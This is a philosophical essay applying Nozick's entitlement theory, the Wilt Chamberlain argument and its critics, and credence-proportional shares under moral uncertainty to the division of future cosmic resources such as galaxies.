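# Historical Entitlement and Patterned Principles for Dividing Future Resources

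## Historical, end-state and patterned principles of distribution

Distributive justice is the branch of political philosophy about who should have what, and on what grounds. Most work on it concerns income and property within a single society, but a few writers have recently asked the same question about cosmic resources, the matter and energy beyond Earth that civilisation could one day reach and use. Philosophers disagree over whether a share is just because of how its holder acquired it or because it fits some favoured arrangement. Both sides can endorse the same division, so the disagreement may have no practical effect until people trade or change their minds.

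Suppose two parties, A and B, agree to divide 100 equally valuable galaxies that nobody held beforehand, with 60 going to A and 40 to B. In one version, A and B are communities with different values, and each will run its galaxies as it sees fit. In the other version, A and B are moral theories, and a single decision maker is unsure which is true. Her credence, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B, so she sets aside 60 galaxies for the purposes that theory A recommends and 40 for the purposes that theory B recommends.

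### Nozick's three principles

The best-known historical account is by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Distributive Justice* (1974), a chapter of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick distrusted the word "distribution" because it suggests somebody handing things out. According to the Fraser Institute's *Entitlement Theory* (2023), an introduction to the chapter, he thought it more neutral to speak of people's holdings, the resources each person controls at a given time. In a free society, nobody divides up the total wealth, and its overall spread is a by-product of people making things, swapping them and giving them away. In his entitlement theory, Nozick therefore considers each holding separately and asks whether the holder has a title to it, a right that others must respect whether or not the holding fits anyone's favoured pattern.

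He answers with three principles. Justice in acquisition concerns how someone may acquire something that nobody held before. Justice in transfer concerns how a holding may pass from one person to another, by exchange or gift but not by fraud, and how someone may give it up altogether. Rectification concerns what people owe one another after someone breaks the rules of acquisition or transfer.

In a world without injustice, principles of acquisition and transfer would be enough to settle who is entitled to what. Nozick states them as an inductive definition. A person is entitled to a holding if and only if she justly acquired it when it was unheld, or received it by a just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. To check a title, one traces it back through each transfer to the original acquisition, and every step must have been just. The Fraser Institute gives the example of Smith stealing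 Brown's car and giving it to Jones. Even if Jones accepted the gift in good faith, he has no title to the car, because Smith had none to pass on.

On this theory, a distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold under it. Nozick's central claim follows from this: "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He compares just transfers to valid rules of inference, which lead from true premises only to true conclusions, and notes one difference. A statement that could be validly deduced from true premises is true, however people came to believe it. But a thief does not own stolen goods just because his victims could have given them to him, since entitlement depends on what actually happened. Suppose A and B first settle on 50 galaxies each, and A then seizes ten of B's. A free agreement could also have produced the resulting 60 and 40, but A has no title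 to ten of the 60.

Nozick never spelled out the three principles in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* treats this as a serious gap that has misled critics. The philosopher G. A. Cohen took "just steps" to mean any steps free of injustice. In his example, a rolling pin accidentally rolls from one man's kitchen into another's, and the second man mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, so on Cohen's reading the second man now owns the pin. According to the encyclopedia, however, Nozick left readers to fill in the principles from their own intuitions, and most will think a transfer requires some informed and voluntary dealing between the two people.

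That seems right about rolling pins, but intuitions about galaxies are much weaker. The 60/40 agreement is also an awkward fit, because it cannot be a transfer when neither party had anything to hand over. Any title would have to come from acquisition, under whatever conditions govern taking unowned things, such as the Lockean proviso that the taking must not leave others worse off.

### End-state principles

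Under a historical principle, such as the entitlement theory, the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about, so people's past actions can give them different claims now. Under an end-state principle, justice depends only on how large the shares are, not on who has which share or why. Nozick points out that any two distributions with the same share sizes must then be equally just. Anyone who accepts 60 galaxies for A and 40 for B on end-state grounds alone must therefore be equally content with 40 for A and 60 for B.

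The Fraser Institute illustrates what this leaves out with two children and their Halloween sweets. Jill has three Snickers bars, while Jane has 27 hard candies and a Kit-Kat. Jane may have robbed Jill, or Jill may have traded everything else away because she loves Snickers. An adult who counts the sweets cannot tell which happened, but on Nozick's view the justice of the holdings depends on it.

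A table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists incomes for three people, here called P, Q and R, and shows how the different kinds of principle apply to the same figures.

| Distribution | P | Q | R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

A utilitarian who uses income as a stand-in for welfare picks D2, which has the largest total. An egalitarian picks D1, where the incomes are closest together. John Rawls's difference principle, which favours making the worst-off position as good as possible, also selects D1, because its lowest income is 9, compared with 4 and 8 in the others. All three are end-state principles, and the table contains all the information needed to apply them.

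Someone who wants to reward effort needs to know how long each person worked, which the table doesn't show. If Q and R work equal hours and P works two and a half times as long as either, pay in proportion to hours gives D3. Nozick's theory depends instead on how the incomes arose. In the encyclopedia's version of the story, D2 is what the three earn when Q holds P as a slave and employs R as overseer, D1 is what they earn when P has to endure similar treatment for one week a month, and D3 is what they earn when P is free. An entitlement theorist rejects D1 and D2 because they result from forced labour, and accepts D3 provided that its incomes came from free dealings. If P had worked no longer than the others and had received the extra 12 as a gift, D3 would no longer fit the effort principle, but P would still be entitled to the 20.

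The encyclopedia takes the slavery story to show that something is badly wrong with any principle that needs only the table to judge a distribution. The objection is weaker against a theory like Rawls's, which combines an end-state principle for income with separate rules about liberty. For the galaxies, the corresponding fact would be whether B agreed to the bargain freely or because A had threatened something worse.

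An end-state principle can apply to a period of time as well as to a single moment. Schmidtz (2006), in *Nozick*, a chapter of his book *The Elements of Justice*, describes two families, the Smiths and the Joneses, with the same jobs at the same factory. The Joneses started three years earlier, so they get each seniority rise three years before the Smiths. The two families' pay in a given month is unequal, but their lifetime incomes may be equal. Schmidtz reserves "time-slice" for principles that apply to one moment and uses "end-state" for the wider class. Nozick had noticed the difference but thought it mattered little, because an egalitarian who adds up many moments still ignores how people acquired their shares.

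The choice of period could matter a good deal for cosmic resources. If the test is the average over all time, A could hold all 100 galaxies for the first 60 percent of the future and B could hold them all for the rest. The totals would match a 60/40 split, but A's last generation would face eviction.

### Patterned principles, and how the categories cross

Nozick calls a principle patterned if it makes shares vary with some "natural dimension", such as need, merit or usefulness to society. The dimension may also be a weighted sum of several features, or a ranking in which a second feature counts only to break ties in the first. He admits that he has no general test for what makes a dimension natural, but he needs the restriction because someone could invent an artificial feature to match any set of holdings. Patterned principles usually take the form "to each according to" some feature, and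 the Fraser Institute gives wealth in proportion to height as a deliberately silly example.

Patterned and historical principles overlap. Distribution according to past moral merit is patterned because shares vary with merit, and historical because people earned that merit by their actions. Distribution according to I.Q. is patterned but not historical, because it requires only a list of current scores. Nozick's own theory is historical but not patterned. People get their holdings from wages, gambling, gifts, interest or lucky finds, so no single feature of the holders explains the resulting distribution. He grants that the distribution will contain some patterns, because people mostly give things up only in return for something they want.

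Equal shares are harder to classify. Equality is an end-state principle, because whether shares are equal depends on the structure of the distribution, and it does not tie anyone's share to a personal feature. Nozick nevertheless extends the word "pattern" to end-state principles so that he can use one argument against them all. In that argument, fans of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain upset a favoured distribution by paying to watch him. The narrower sense of "patterned" is more useful for the galaxies, where it matters whether a share depends on some feature of A and B that can change.

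Even a convinced entitlement theorist may have a use for patterned principles. Nozick, in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, suggests that some of them could serve as rough rules of thumb for rectifying past injustice. Where records are poor and the worst-off group probably contains many descendants of victims, a rule that makes that group as well off as possible might come close to what a full historical inquiry would recommend. He thinks this particular rule may well be implausible, but the concession is a large one. He also says that nobody can use his theory to condemn a scheme of transfer payments unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme. This concession applies less to galaxies that nobody has ever held, unless A and B owe some of their wealth or bargaining power to earlier wrongs.

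### Credence and updating

In the version with a single decision maker, her credences fix the shares. If she is certain that exactly one of the two theories is true, her credences in them must add up to 1. Giving each theory a fraction of the galaxies equal to her credence in it produces credence-proportional shares, here 60 and 40. The principle resembles distribution by I.Q. more than reward for merit, because only the present values of her credences affect the division, not the reading and arguing that formed them.

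Credences also change in response to new evidence or argument, a process called updating. Under the standard rule, Bayes' theorem, the decision maker multiplies her old odds by how much more probable the new evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. Suppose she meets a consideration that is twice as probable if theory B is true as if theory A is true. The odds of A to B go from 60:40 to 60:80, and her credence in A falls to 3/7, or about 0.43, so credence-proportional shares would now be about 43 and 57. It is less clear how to attach such probabilities to a philosophical argument than to a medical test, but people do become more and less confident in moral theories, and a change of this size is not extreme.

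### Proposals to divide the cosmos among values

The 2025 post *Stratified Utopia* describes a future in which galaxies are shared out in this way, with different human values each getting the part of the universe that suits them. The post sorts values into two clusters. Mundane values, such as raising children or having friends round at the weekend, are tied to familiar places and the near future, and need only modest resources. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, give equal weight to all times and places, and on these values twice the resources are twice as good. According to the post, learning that the universe was ten times larger would do nothing for the part of a person that enjoys parties, and a distant galaxy would be no substitute for Jerusalem or Mecca to someone who holds those places sacred. Earth and its neighbourhood can therefore go to the mundane values and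 the distant galaxies to the exotic ones, and each cluster gets nearly everything it could have had.

A footnote in the post gives a numerical example of this. The mundane side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the exotic side values them the other way round. If each side takes half of both kinds, each scores 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side everything distant, each scores 100.

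Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, also from 2025, describes a similar arrangement, in which people with common-sense values take the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, take every other accessible galaxy. It adds that differences in patience and attitude to risk may give groups further reasons to trade. But it predicts little gain from trade when both sides value resources without limit and care equally about all times. The 60/40 case is of this kind, because one galaxy is as good as another and whatever A gains, B loses.

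Moral uncertainty does not by itself lead someone to divide resources. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of someone with credence 0.51 in exotic values and 0.49 in mundane ones. If she follows whichever theory she finds most probable, she gives everything to exotic values. The decision maker with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would assign all 100 galaxies to theory A by the same rule. She needs another reason to divide them, and that reason may also affect whether the shares should later follow her credences.

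*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of such an outcome at about 5 percent, by multiplying rough guesses for four premises: that resources go to the values that care about them most (75 percent), that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the allocation happens (50 percent), that they still favour different resources at that point (45 percent), and that the allocation then lasts (30 percent). The paper notes that these figures could easily shift, but the last is the lowest. Binding contracts, or the advantage of defenders over attackers, might keep the boundaries in place. But an agreement made today might not bind anyone in the far future, and people who came to care more about a resource would have a motive to seize it.

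That is a forecast about whether the parties would keep to a division. Whether they ought to is a separate question, and it depends on whether the 60/40 agreement settles who owns what or only who should hold what for now. In one version of the case, community B may come to need far more than community A. In the other, the decision maker's credence in theory A may fall to 0.43, and credence-proportional shares would then require her to move about 17 galaxies from A's purposes to B's. If the agreement gave A a title to its share, neither change is a ground for taking any of it back. But if A was due only whatever share fitted the pattern at the time, it has no complaint when that share shrinks.

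## The Wilt Chamberlain argument and its critics

Nozick's best-known argument that titles survive a change of pattern is a brief story about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, in the section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* headed "How Liberty Upsets Patterns". Philosophers have argued about it ever since. If the argument works, people with just shares may use them freely and keep what results, however far the outcome departs from the pattern that originally justified those shares.

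### The example

Nozick asks readers to choose the distribution they think most just, such as equal shares or shares according to need, and to suppose that a society has achieved it exactly. He calls this distribution D1. Wilt Chamberlain, one of the most famous athletes in America at the time, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. Over the season a million people come, and each drops a quarter into a box with his name on it. Chamberlain ends up with an extra $250,000, which is more than anyone else has. Nozick calls the new distribution D2.

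The fans each have a quarter less, but they have seen the player they wanted to see. People who dislike basketball hold what they held before. Nozick asks whether D2 is unjust and, if it is, what made it so.

Sanchez (2011), in *What’s Really Wrong with the Wilt Chamberlain Argument?*, points out that the $250,000 in Nozick's example was the salary in Chamberlain's contract with the Los Angeles Lakers, a record that many people thought outrageous. Nozick probably chose Chamberlain because critics of inequality were already using him as an example.

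Abolishing private business would not remove the problem. In a second version, which the Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* summarises, a socialist society meets everyone's needs and everyone does an allotted day's work. Chamberlain could still play after hours for anyone willing to pay. People want things beyond what they need, and Nozick gives himself as an example. He liked to write in the books he read, which he could not do with Harvard's copies, and no society would give him a Harvard library of his own. He therefore needed some way to earn a little extra to buy books.

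### The steps of the argument

Nozick draws two conclusions from the example. One is about the justice of D2:

1. D1 is just, so everyone is entitled to what they hold under it.
2. People who are entitled to a holding may transfer it to anyone willing to take it.
3. Whoever receives a holding in this way may keep all of it.
4. A million fans freely transfer 25 cents each to Chamberlain, and nobody outside the bargain has a just complaint.
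5. A distribution that arises from a just one by just transfers alone is itself just.
6. Therefore D2 is just, although it no longer fits the pattern.

The other is about what it would take to keep the pattern in place:

7. People who are free to use their holdings will go on making transfers that upset the pattern.
8. Anyone who wants to preserve the pattern must either stop those transfers or take back what people gain from them.
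9. Therefore preserving a pattern requires continual interference with people's lives.

Rodgers and Rodgers (2017) argue in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux* that if D2 is just, the reasons for favoring D1 can no longer pick out a single just distribution. A critic who would tax Chamberlain but leave him part of the money, producing a distribution D3, must likewise accept that both D1 and D3 are just. Only someone who would take back every extra cent can insist on D1 alone. This does limited damage to patterned principles, because many of them never required one exact distribution. A rule that everyone must have enough to live on is compatible with D1, D2 and D3, though a fan who gambled away his last dollar would break even this pattern.

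A popular version of the argument is weaker than Nozick's own. *The entitlement theory of justice*, Michael Green's 2010 lecture notes from Pomona College, presents this version, in which patterned principles are intolerable because they would require an intolerable ban on paying to watch Chamberlain. A student in Green's class pointed out that if the pattern is equal opportunity, people can pay their taxes for the schools and spend whatever is left on basketball. Only a very strict egalitarian would have to ban the payments.

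Eric Mack, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick and is one of his leading defenders, denies that Nozick accused anyone of wanting a ban. Someone who favors a patterned principle can let the season go ahead and redistribute the $250,000 afterwards. Mack thinks such a person must then explain how injustice got into D2 when D1 was just and all the payments were harmless. Saying that D2 fails the pattern doesn't explain this, because the two sides disagree about whether failing the pattern makes D2 unjust. Nozick illustrates the difficulty with a third party who had no claim on the fan's quarter while the fan held it. It is hard to see how he acquires one when the fan hands the quarter to Chamberlain.

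The other problem Mack raises is about what people were entitled to do with their holdings under D1. If the fans' money was justly theirs, they should have been able to spend it. Redistributing the results seems to take back that entitlement.

### Whether D1 made people full owners

In his 1975 review of the book, "Libertarianism Without Foundations", Thomas Nagel complained that Nozick "starts from the unargued premise that individuals have certain inviolable rights" (quoted in Mark Friedman's post *ASU Turns Forty, and Thomas Nagel Recants…Sort Of* on his blog Natural Rights Libertarian). Applied to Chamberlain, the complaint is that the example assumes that D1 gave people full ownership of their shares. Cheyney Ryan pressed a similar objection in 1977. Someone who favours equal shares need not think that people have an unlimited right to give their shares away, or that the next holder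 receives them free of all further claims. If D1 never included those rights, taxing Chamberlain does not take away anything that D1 gave to anybody.

Limited rights of this sort are common. A student entitled to a room in a university residence for the year can lock the door and have friends to stay. She has a right to the room even though she cannot sell it or leave it to her sister.

Mack answers that the argument starts from a premise the believer in patterns accepts, that the fans' money justly belongs to them, rather than from a libertarian view of ownership. The believer in patterns must then explain how this fits with taking away the results when the fans spend it. Mack quotes Hillel Steiner's quip that patterned theories "create rights to interfere with the rights that they have created". The Fraser Institute goes further and says that if people may not dispose of their shares as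 they choose, it seems they were never entitled to them.

That last claim is too strong, because it would deprive the student of her room. Mack's version is more careful, and it does apply to one kind of egalitarian, who hands out money, tells everybody to spend it as they please and then objects when they do. Money is also a harder case than a room, because it is mainly for spending. But a right to spend can have limits. When a government hands out the shares, it could tell people that they may buy whatever they like but that large receipts will be taxed. The tension Mack describes would then disappear, because the government would have promised only a limited right from the start.

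Sanchez, who is sympathetic to Nozick, thinks a defender of patterned principles should make this move. On this view, D1 gives people a right to a fraction of the total, not to the particular assets that make up that fraction today. He compares it to an equal share of the floor at a yoga studio, where each person gets less space when more people arrive, though nobody has taken anything from anyone. Newborn children are a more serious case, because if every child is entitled to a share, each birth requires a transfer from people who already hold something, even though having a child is no injustice. A critic who understands D1 this way has an answer to Nozick's puzzle about the third party, because the third party had a claim on the total all along.

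Under a patterned principle, people cannot count on keeping particular things. Rodgers and Rodgers stress that a pattern may require redistribution even if nobody trades. Suppose two neighbours have 100 apples each. One stores all of hers, and the other eats 80 of his. Equality now requires her to hand over 40, leaving them with 60 each, and she has to wonder in what sense the apples were hers. Mack says that under such a theory "we will quickly learn the foolishness" of calling any income just, because a later calculation may reclassify it.

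Some theories, such as Ronald Dworkin's, avoid the apple case. Dworkin's theory gives people equal resources at the start and leaves them to bear the consequences of their own choices, so the man who ate his apples has no claim. A strict egalitarian cannot say this, but can still promise everyone an equal share of whatever there is and keep that promise. Rodgers and Rodgers reply that a good theory of justice must let people know that what is theirs will stay theirs unless they part with it. This security is valuable, but to say that every good theory must provide it comes close to assuming that justice consists of historical titles, the conclusion the example was meant to establish.

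Friedman tries to supply the missing foundation. On his reading, Nozick holds that adults are inviolable because they are rational agents, and that forcing them to give up justly acquired property is not a fitting way to treat such agents. Nagel came to accept part of this view. In a foreword for the book's fortieth anniversary, he praised Nozick's account of rights as limits on what others may do to a person, but denied that they include an unlimited natural right to acquire and dispose of property. Friedman finds this distinction arbitrary. He argues that if respect for autonomy protects people's choice to say hateful things, it must also protect their choices about money.

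The two kinds of choice differ, though, because a right to property requires other people, who are also rational agents, to stay off a piece of land, while a right to speak usually does not. Respect for agency may well support some property rights, but it would take much more argument to show that they are unlimited, or that an equal share under D1 must include them.

### From a right to give to a right to keep

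Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Wilt Chamberlain Revisited* (1995) that even if the fans may give their quarters to whomever they like, Chamberlain may not be entitled to keep them all. In a passage that Jankovic and Block (2022) quote and attack in *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?*, she says that he was paid for talents he did not earn "in a strict Lockean sense", and that he can profit from them only because of the society he lives in. She thinks owners have a right to the physical things they own, but not to the surplus, the part of the price that comes from scarcity rather than from the owner's work.

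Suppose Chamberlain would have played the season for $50,000, because no other job would pay him more. The remaining $200,000 is what economists call rent, a payment above what it takes to get someone to do the work. He receives it because there is only one of him and a million people want to watch him. In *Left-Libertarianism* (2004), Fried describes a "left Lockean" tradition that lets people keep only the value added by their own labour. On this view, taxing away much of the $200,000 takes nothing that was Chamberlain's, though its defenders would still have to determine how much of his value on the court came from training and how much from being over seven feet tall.

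Bruenig (2013) reports in *The late Nozick warmed up to coercive violence* that the writer Mike Konczal suggested people have a right to pay their money to anyone they want but no right to receive and keep whatever others pay them.

Jankovic and Block give the fullest reply to the part of Fried's objection that concerns society's contribution. They argue that the fans used the same roads and schools as Chamberlain, so if using them creates a debt, the fans owe one too. Charging him more because he used them more successfully is, in their view, a tax on talent. They add that if he does not deserve the surplus, it does not follow that anybody else does, and conclude sarcastically that the authorities should make him burn the money or throw it in a river.

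The point about roads is a good objection to seeing the tax as a bill for services. The point about the river is less persuasive. If nobody has a prior claim to the $200,000, a government needs a rule for dividing it rather than a person who deserves it, and a patterned principle is such a rule.

Fitz-Claridge (2015), in *“Wilt Chamberlain Revisited” Revisited*, replies to Fried on different grounds. Fried claims to accept the basics of Locke's theory of property and Nozick's theory of entitlement, but Fitz-Claridge argues that these do not support her split between a thing and its surplus value.

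Nozick complained that writers on distribution focus on recipients and overlook givers. For instance, they ask whether anyone has a right to inherit, but seldom whether anyone has a right to bequeath. In the Chamberlain example, limiting what he may keep also limits how much a fan can benefit him. Under a 70 percent tax, a fan who wants him to end up with 25 cents has to pay about 83. Under a 100 percent tax, no amount she pays will make him better off.

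That seems to me the best answer to Fried and Konczal, and it shows that the right to give and the right to keep are harder to separate than they suggest. It also limits what Nozick can conclude from the example, because a fan can make Chamberlain full owner of her quarter only if she fully owned it herself. If her share under D1 came with a condition that large receipts are taxable, Chamberlain receives the quarter subject to that condition.

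### People outside the arena

Nozick says that people who stayed at home still have their just shares. In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977), G. A. Cohen answers that the worth of a share depends partly on what others hold. In a hypothetical town with ten houses by the sea, where everyone has the same savings, a schoolteacher with no interest in basketball can bid for a house on equal terms with her neighbours. Once Chamberlain has his $250,000, he can perhaps buy all ten and set the rents. The teacher still has all her money, but she can do less with it, and he now has some power over where she lives.

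Cohen argues that preventing this kind of power is one reason to limit how much a person may hold, however he acquired it. Philosophy, et cetera's *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) quotes his remark that the Chamberlain transaction "looks less harmless when we focus on that consideration". Those affected include people not yet born, who had no chance to refuse a ticket but will grow up in a town where the Chamberlain family owns the seafront.

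Cohen also doubts that the fans consented to D2 in any sense that could justify it. Each fan thinks only about paying one quarter to see one game. Some might have stayed away if they had foreseen how a million quarters would change the distribution of power in their society, especially if they had chosen D1 because they cared about equality.

A defender of Nozick can reply that ignorance of remote consequences does not normally undo a bargain. Someone who sells a house cannot demand it back when the buyer resells it at twice the price. This shows that no individual fan can ask Chamberlain for a refund, but Cohen's objection does not depend on refunds. Nozick uses the fans' free choices to justify the whole distribution, and consenting to a payment is different from consenting to an outcome that nobody had in mind.

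The objection about power is harder to answer, although it needs qualification. Many things that harm a person's prospects are not unjust to her. For example, a new bakery reduces the value of the old one, and a rich newcomer who wants a house raises house prices. Cohen has to show that at some point such losses give people a just complaint. Mack asks why anyone should expect the side effects of fortunes like Chamberlain's to be bad on balance. The philosopher Gordon Barnes answered in 2016 that one season may be harmless, but a long series of similar bargains leads to extreme inequality, with many further harms. He added that Mack had given no evidence for his optimism.

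Rodgers and Rodgers reply that neither Nozick nor Mack ignored such effects. Nozick seems to extend the Lockean proviso, his limit on taking unowned things, to later transfers. Mack's own proviso forbids people to use their holdings in ways that severely disable others from using their talents and energies in the world. He gives Hong Kong as an example of a place where latecomers have no unowned land to claim but plenty of other opportunities. Both men also cite economists and historians for the view that markets tend to increase opportunities. Rodgers and Rodgers say they do not try to settle that empirical question.

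These provisos answer the charge of neglect, but they address only part of Cohen's worry. The schoolteacher may have more opportunities than she would have had if nobody owned anything, and still live under a landlord who can raise her rent at will. Mack's proviso would protect her if Chamberlain used his houses to shut her out of economic life altogether, but probably not otherwise. The provisos also qualify the rule that just steps lead to just results. If the combined effect of a series of transfers can violate a proviso, then checking each transfer separately is not enough to show that the outcome is just.

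Sanchez reaches a similar conclusion from a case that libertarians ought to accept. Thousands of factories each release a little gas. No single factory makes a perceptible difference, but together they cause an ecological disaster that damages people's health and property. Once the owners know the science, those who keep emitting without agreeing on limits are plausibly acting wrongly, because their emissions contribute to the total.

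Nozick's comparison of just transfers with valid inferences suggests that justice, like truth, is preserved through any number of steps. High probability is not preserved in this way. A claim that is 99.9 percent likely to be true is safe to accept, but the chance that a thousand such independent claims are all true is only about 37 percent. Whether justice resembles truth or high probability in this respect is a substantive question that the comparison with logic cannot settle.

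Nozick saw that the rules of transfer could include the pattern, by forbidding payments that upset it or requiring transfers to compensate for them, but he did not think the correct rules would do so. Sanchez says this begs the question. Matt Zwolinski, another philosopher sympathetic to libertarianism, commented under the post that the argument can also be read as a reductio, since a theory that condemns the fans' payments looks implausible. But he added that a critic can avoid condemning them, because the payments may be innocent and still give rise to a claim for some redistribution, much as a birth does.

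### Continual interference

The claim that patterns need continual interference is easier to accept than the claim that D2 is just, because people trade, save and give things away, which would soon upset nearly any precise pattern. It is harder to say why this counts against patterns. Bruenig responds, "ok that's fine, let's do that then", since property institutions need constant state intervention as well. Police stop burglars and courts evict trespassers, which could also be described as interfering with people's lives.

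Green makes the same point in his Pomona lectures. Every right to something from others restricts what those others may do. A homeowner's right, for example, limits the liberty of everyone who would like to walk in. Showing that a tax limits liberty therefore shows very little. In Pomona College's *Nozick on Justice*, he applies this to school taxes. Such a tax violates people's rights if they have a right to keep everything they earn, but it is part of respecting children's rights if children have a right to equal educational opportunities. Locke himself thought that someone in desperate need has a right to a rich person's surplus food, in which case the rich person interferes by withholding it.

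One reply on Nozick's behalf is that a burglar can avoid the police by not burgling, whereas the authorities in a patterned society act against people who did nothing wrong, because a million harmless choices together upset the pattern. I think this reply has some merit, since it explains why continual redistribution can feel arbitrary in a way that policing does not. But it still depends on whether the money rightfully belonged to Chamberlain when the collector arrived. If it did, the redistribution is a wrong repeated every year, and if it did not, the collector is only recovering what somebody else was due. Sanchez is therefore right that the interference claim has little force unless the argument that D2 is just has already succeeded.

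### A tax announced in advance

John Rawls had a further answer, about how a just society interferes. His difference principle governs a society's basic institutions over people's whole lives, because individually fair exchanges can gradually erode the fair background conditions they depend on. It does not require officials to restore a particular distribution after exchanges like Chamberlain's. Citizens know the tax rules when they make their plans, so, in Rawls's words, there are "no unannounced and unpredictable interferences" with what they expect and acquire.

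Suppose the law has always taxed large windfalls at 70 percent. Chamberlain then knows when he signs that he can expect to keep $75,000 of the $250,000, and if that is too little, he can ask for a larger share of each ticket or spend the winter doing something else. The fans can look up the rate too. Collecting the $175,000 therefore upsets nobody's settled plans. This fully answers the charge that officials are confiscating his earnings without warning.

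Mack doubts that the rules could stay fixed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that needs, preferences and opportunities change unpredictably, so a state that aims to do as much as possible for the worst off will have to keep changing its taxes in ways nobody could foresee. Rawls conceded that even a well-ordered society always needs some adjustments to its institutions. Each adjustment is likely to disappoint people who relied on the earlier rules.

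A state could announce a formula instead of a tax rate, such as setting each year's tax at whatever level does most for the lowest incomes. Chamberlain would then know the rule years ahead but not his bill. Barnes thinks this puts him in no worse a position than a free market would, since nobody there can promise him an income either and the fans may switch to baseball. Under both libertarian and patterned principles, he can be told only how his income will be determined, whether by what people choose to pay or by what the pattern assigns.

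Rodgers and Rodgers are right to resist the comparison. If the fans lose interest, Chamberlain earns less next season, but the money in his bank account is still his. A change in the formula can apply to what he has already earned, unless the law exempts it. A pattern that applies to wealth therefore makes it uncertain which holdings are his, while the market makes their value uncertain. Rodgers and Rodgers also suggest that people in wealthy countries can plan around taxes only because those countries do not really try to maintain a pattern.

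There is a trade-off between how predictable a tax is and how closely it keeps to the pattern. A flat 70 percent tax is easy to plan around, but it leaves Chamberlain $75,000 ahead of his former equals. To restore strict equality among him and his million fans, the state would have to divide the whole $250,000 among them, leaving him about 25 cents. He could foresee that and would probably stay at home. Announced taxes therefore suit looser aims, such as funding schools or keeping everyone above a minimum, better than they suit an exact pattern. Collection also matters, since a method that works at a ticket office may not work across cosmic distances.

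Announcing a tax in advance does not make it legitimate, even if the tax is stable and easy to collect. A gang that announces in January that it will take half the money in every wallet in June gives people time to plan, but it still robs them. Advance notice helps Rawls because he thinks a just society has the authority to set the terms on which people hold property, so on his view Chamberlain never acquires a full claim to the $175,000. Someone who believes that D1 had already given the fans unconditional ownership will see the tax announcement as much like the gang's. Advance notice removes the complaint about upset plans, which matters a good deal in practice, but it does not resolve the disagreement about ownership.

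### What D1 has to contain

In a separate argument for strong ownership, Nozick held that patterned principles make other people part-owners of anyone who works, because seizing the results of someone's labour is equivalent to seizing hours of it. Mack regards this argument as more external than the Chamberlain example, since it appeals to a view about persons that a believer in patterns may not share. Because it concerns labour, it also gives less support to ownership of holdings that nobody's work produced.

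The Chamberlain example is still a good argument against anyone who accepts that D1 gives people a right to transfer their shares and gives recipients a right to keep them. Such a person cannot object to D2 merely because it breaks the pattern, or tax Chamberlain merely to restore it. Many people think of their own money in something close to this way, which may be why the example is so persuasive. But a critic who says from the start that D1 gives people only conditional shares, or fractions of a changing total, can reject D2 without contradiction. The example cannot show that this critic is wrong about D1, because it starts with shares people already hold and does not specify what rights came with them.

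## Shares in proportion to credence and how they are reset

A decision maker with credence 0.6 in theory A and 0.4 in theory B could just do what A recommends, so she needs a reason to split her resources. In his 2022 working paper *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Harry Lloyd offers a reason and builds a theory of ownership on it. He also works out what should happen to the shares when her evidence or credences change.

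### Why split at all

Lloyd imagines a banker who plans to give away most of what she earns. She has credence 0.6 in a moral theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of her money, and credence 0.4 in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. The theories agree about everything else. Lloyd thinks it appropriate for her to give 60 percent to global health and 40 percent to the climate charities. He calls a choice appropriate if, roughly, it would be rational for a morally conscientious person, who cares about doing right and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones.

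The most popular rule for moral uncertainty gives a different answer. It scores each option by the strength of the moral reasons for it on each theory, averages the scores using credences as weights, and picks the highest average. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar for the preferred cause is worth five dollars for the other. If the banker gives h percent of her money to global health, the result scores 100 + 4h on the health theory and 500 − 4h on the climate theory. With credences of 0.6 in the health theory and 0.4 in the climate theory, the weighted average is 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when she gives everything to global health. On the same assumptions, her whole budget would switch to climate charities as soon as her credence in the health theory fell below one half. Someone who divides galaxies this way would move all 100 of them when her credence in theory A fell from 0.6 to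 0.43, whereas credence-proportional shares would move only 17. Both rules are therefore sensitive to changes of mind, but proportional division is less so.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt earlier examined a rule that treats moral theories as parties to a negotiation and sometimes yields the 60/40 split. Lloyd objects that the rule penalises risk-averse theories. If the health theory is moderately risk-averse and the climate theory is not, one version of the rule gives global health only about half of the banker's money. He sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share by a tenth of the budget.

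The case for proportional shares rests largely on intuition. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, report the same intuition about a donor torn between funding deworming pills for distant children and soup kitchens at home. They add that some large donors already seem to act on it. Open Philanthropy, which directed the giving of the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, described an approach that splits its credence among several "worldviews" and allocates some money to each.

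Lloyd admits that intuitions about splitting can be unreliable. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund put four-fifths into stocks. That looks like a bias, and the banker may share it. Lloyd replies that his intuition about the banker survives reflection much better than any he has about investments. He also argues that the usual case for maximising averages is weaker in ethics. A gambler who bets on thousands of independent dice rolls can expect good and bad luck to even out. The banker can't, because a theory that is wrong about one donation to global health will be wrong about every similar donation.

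This gives her a reason to hedge, but not to hedge 60 to 40 rather than 70 to 30. Lloyd gets the ratio from the idea that fairness gives each theory a share of influence equal to her credence in it. Anyone who accepts that idea has to say whether this means her credence when she made the division or her credence now.

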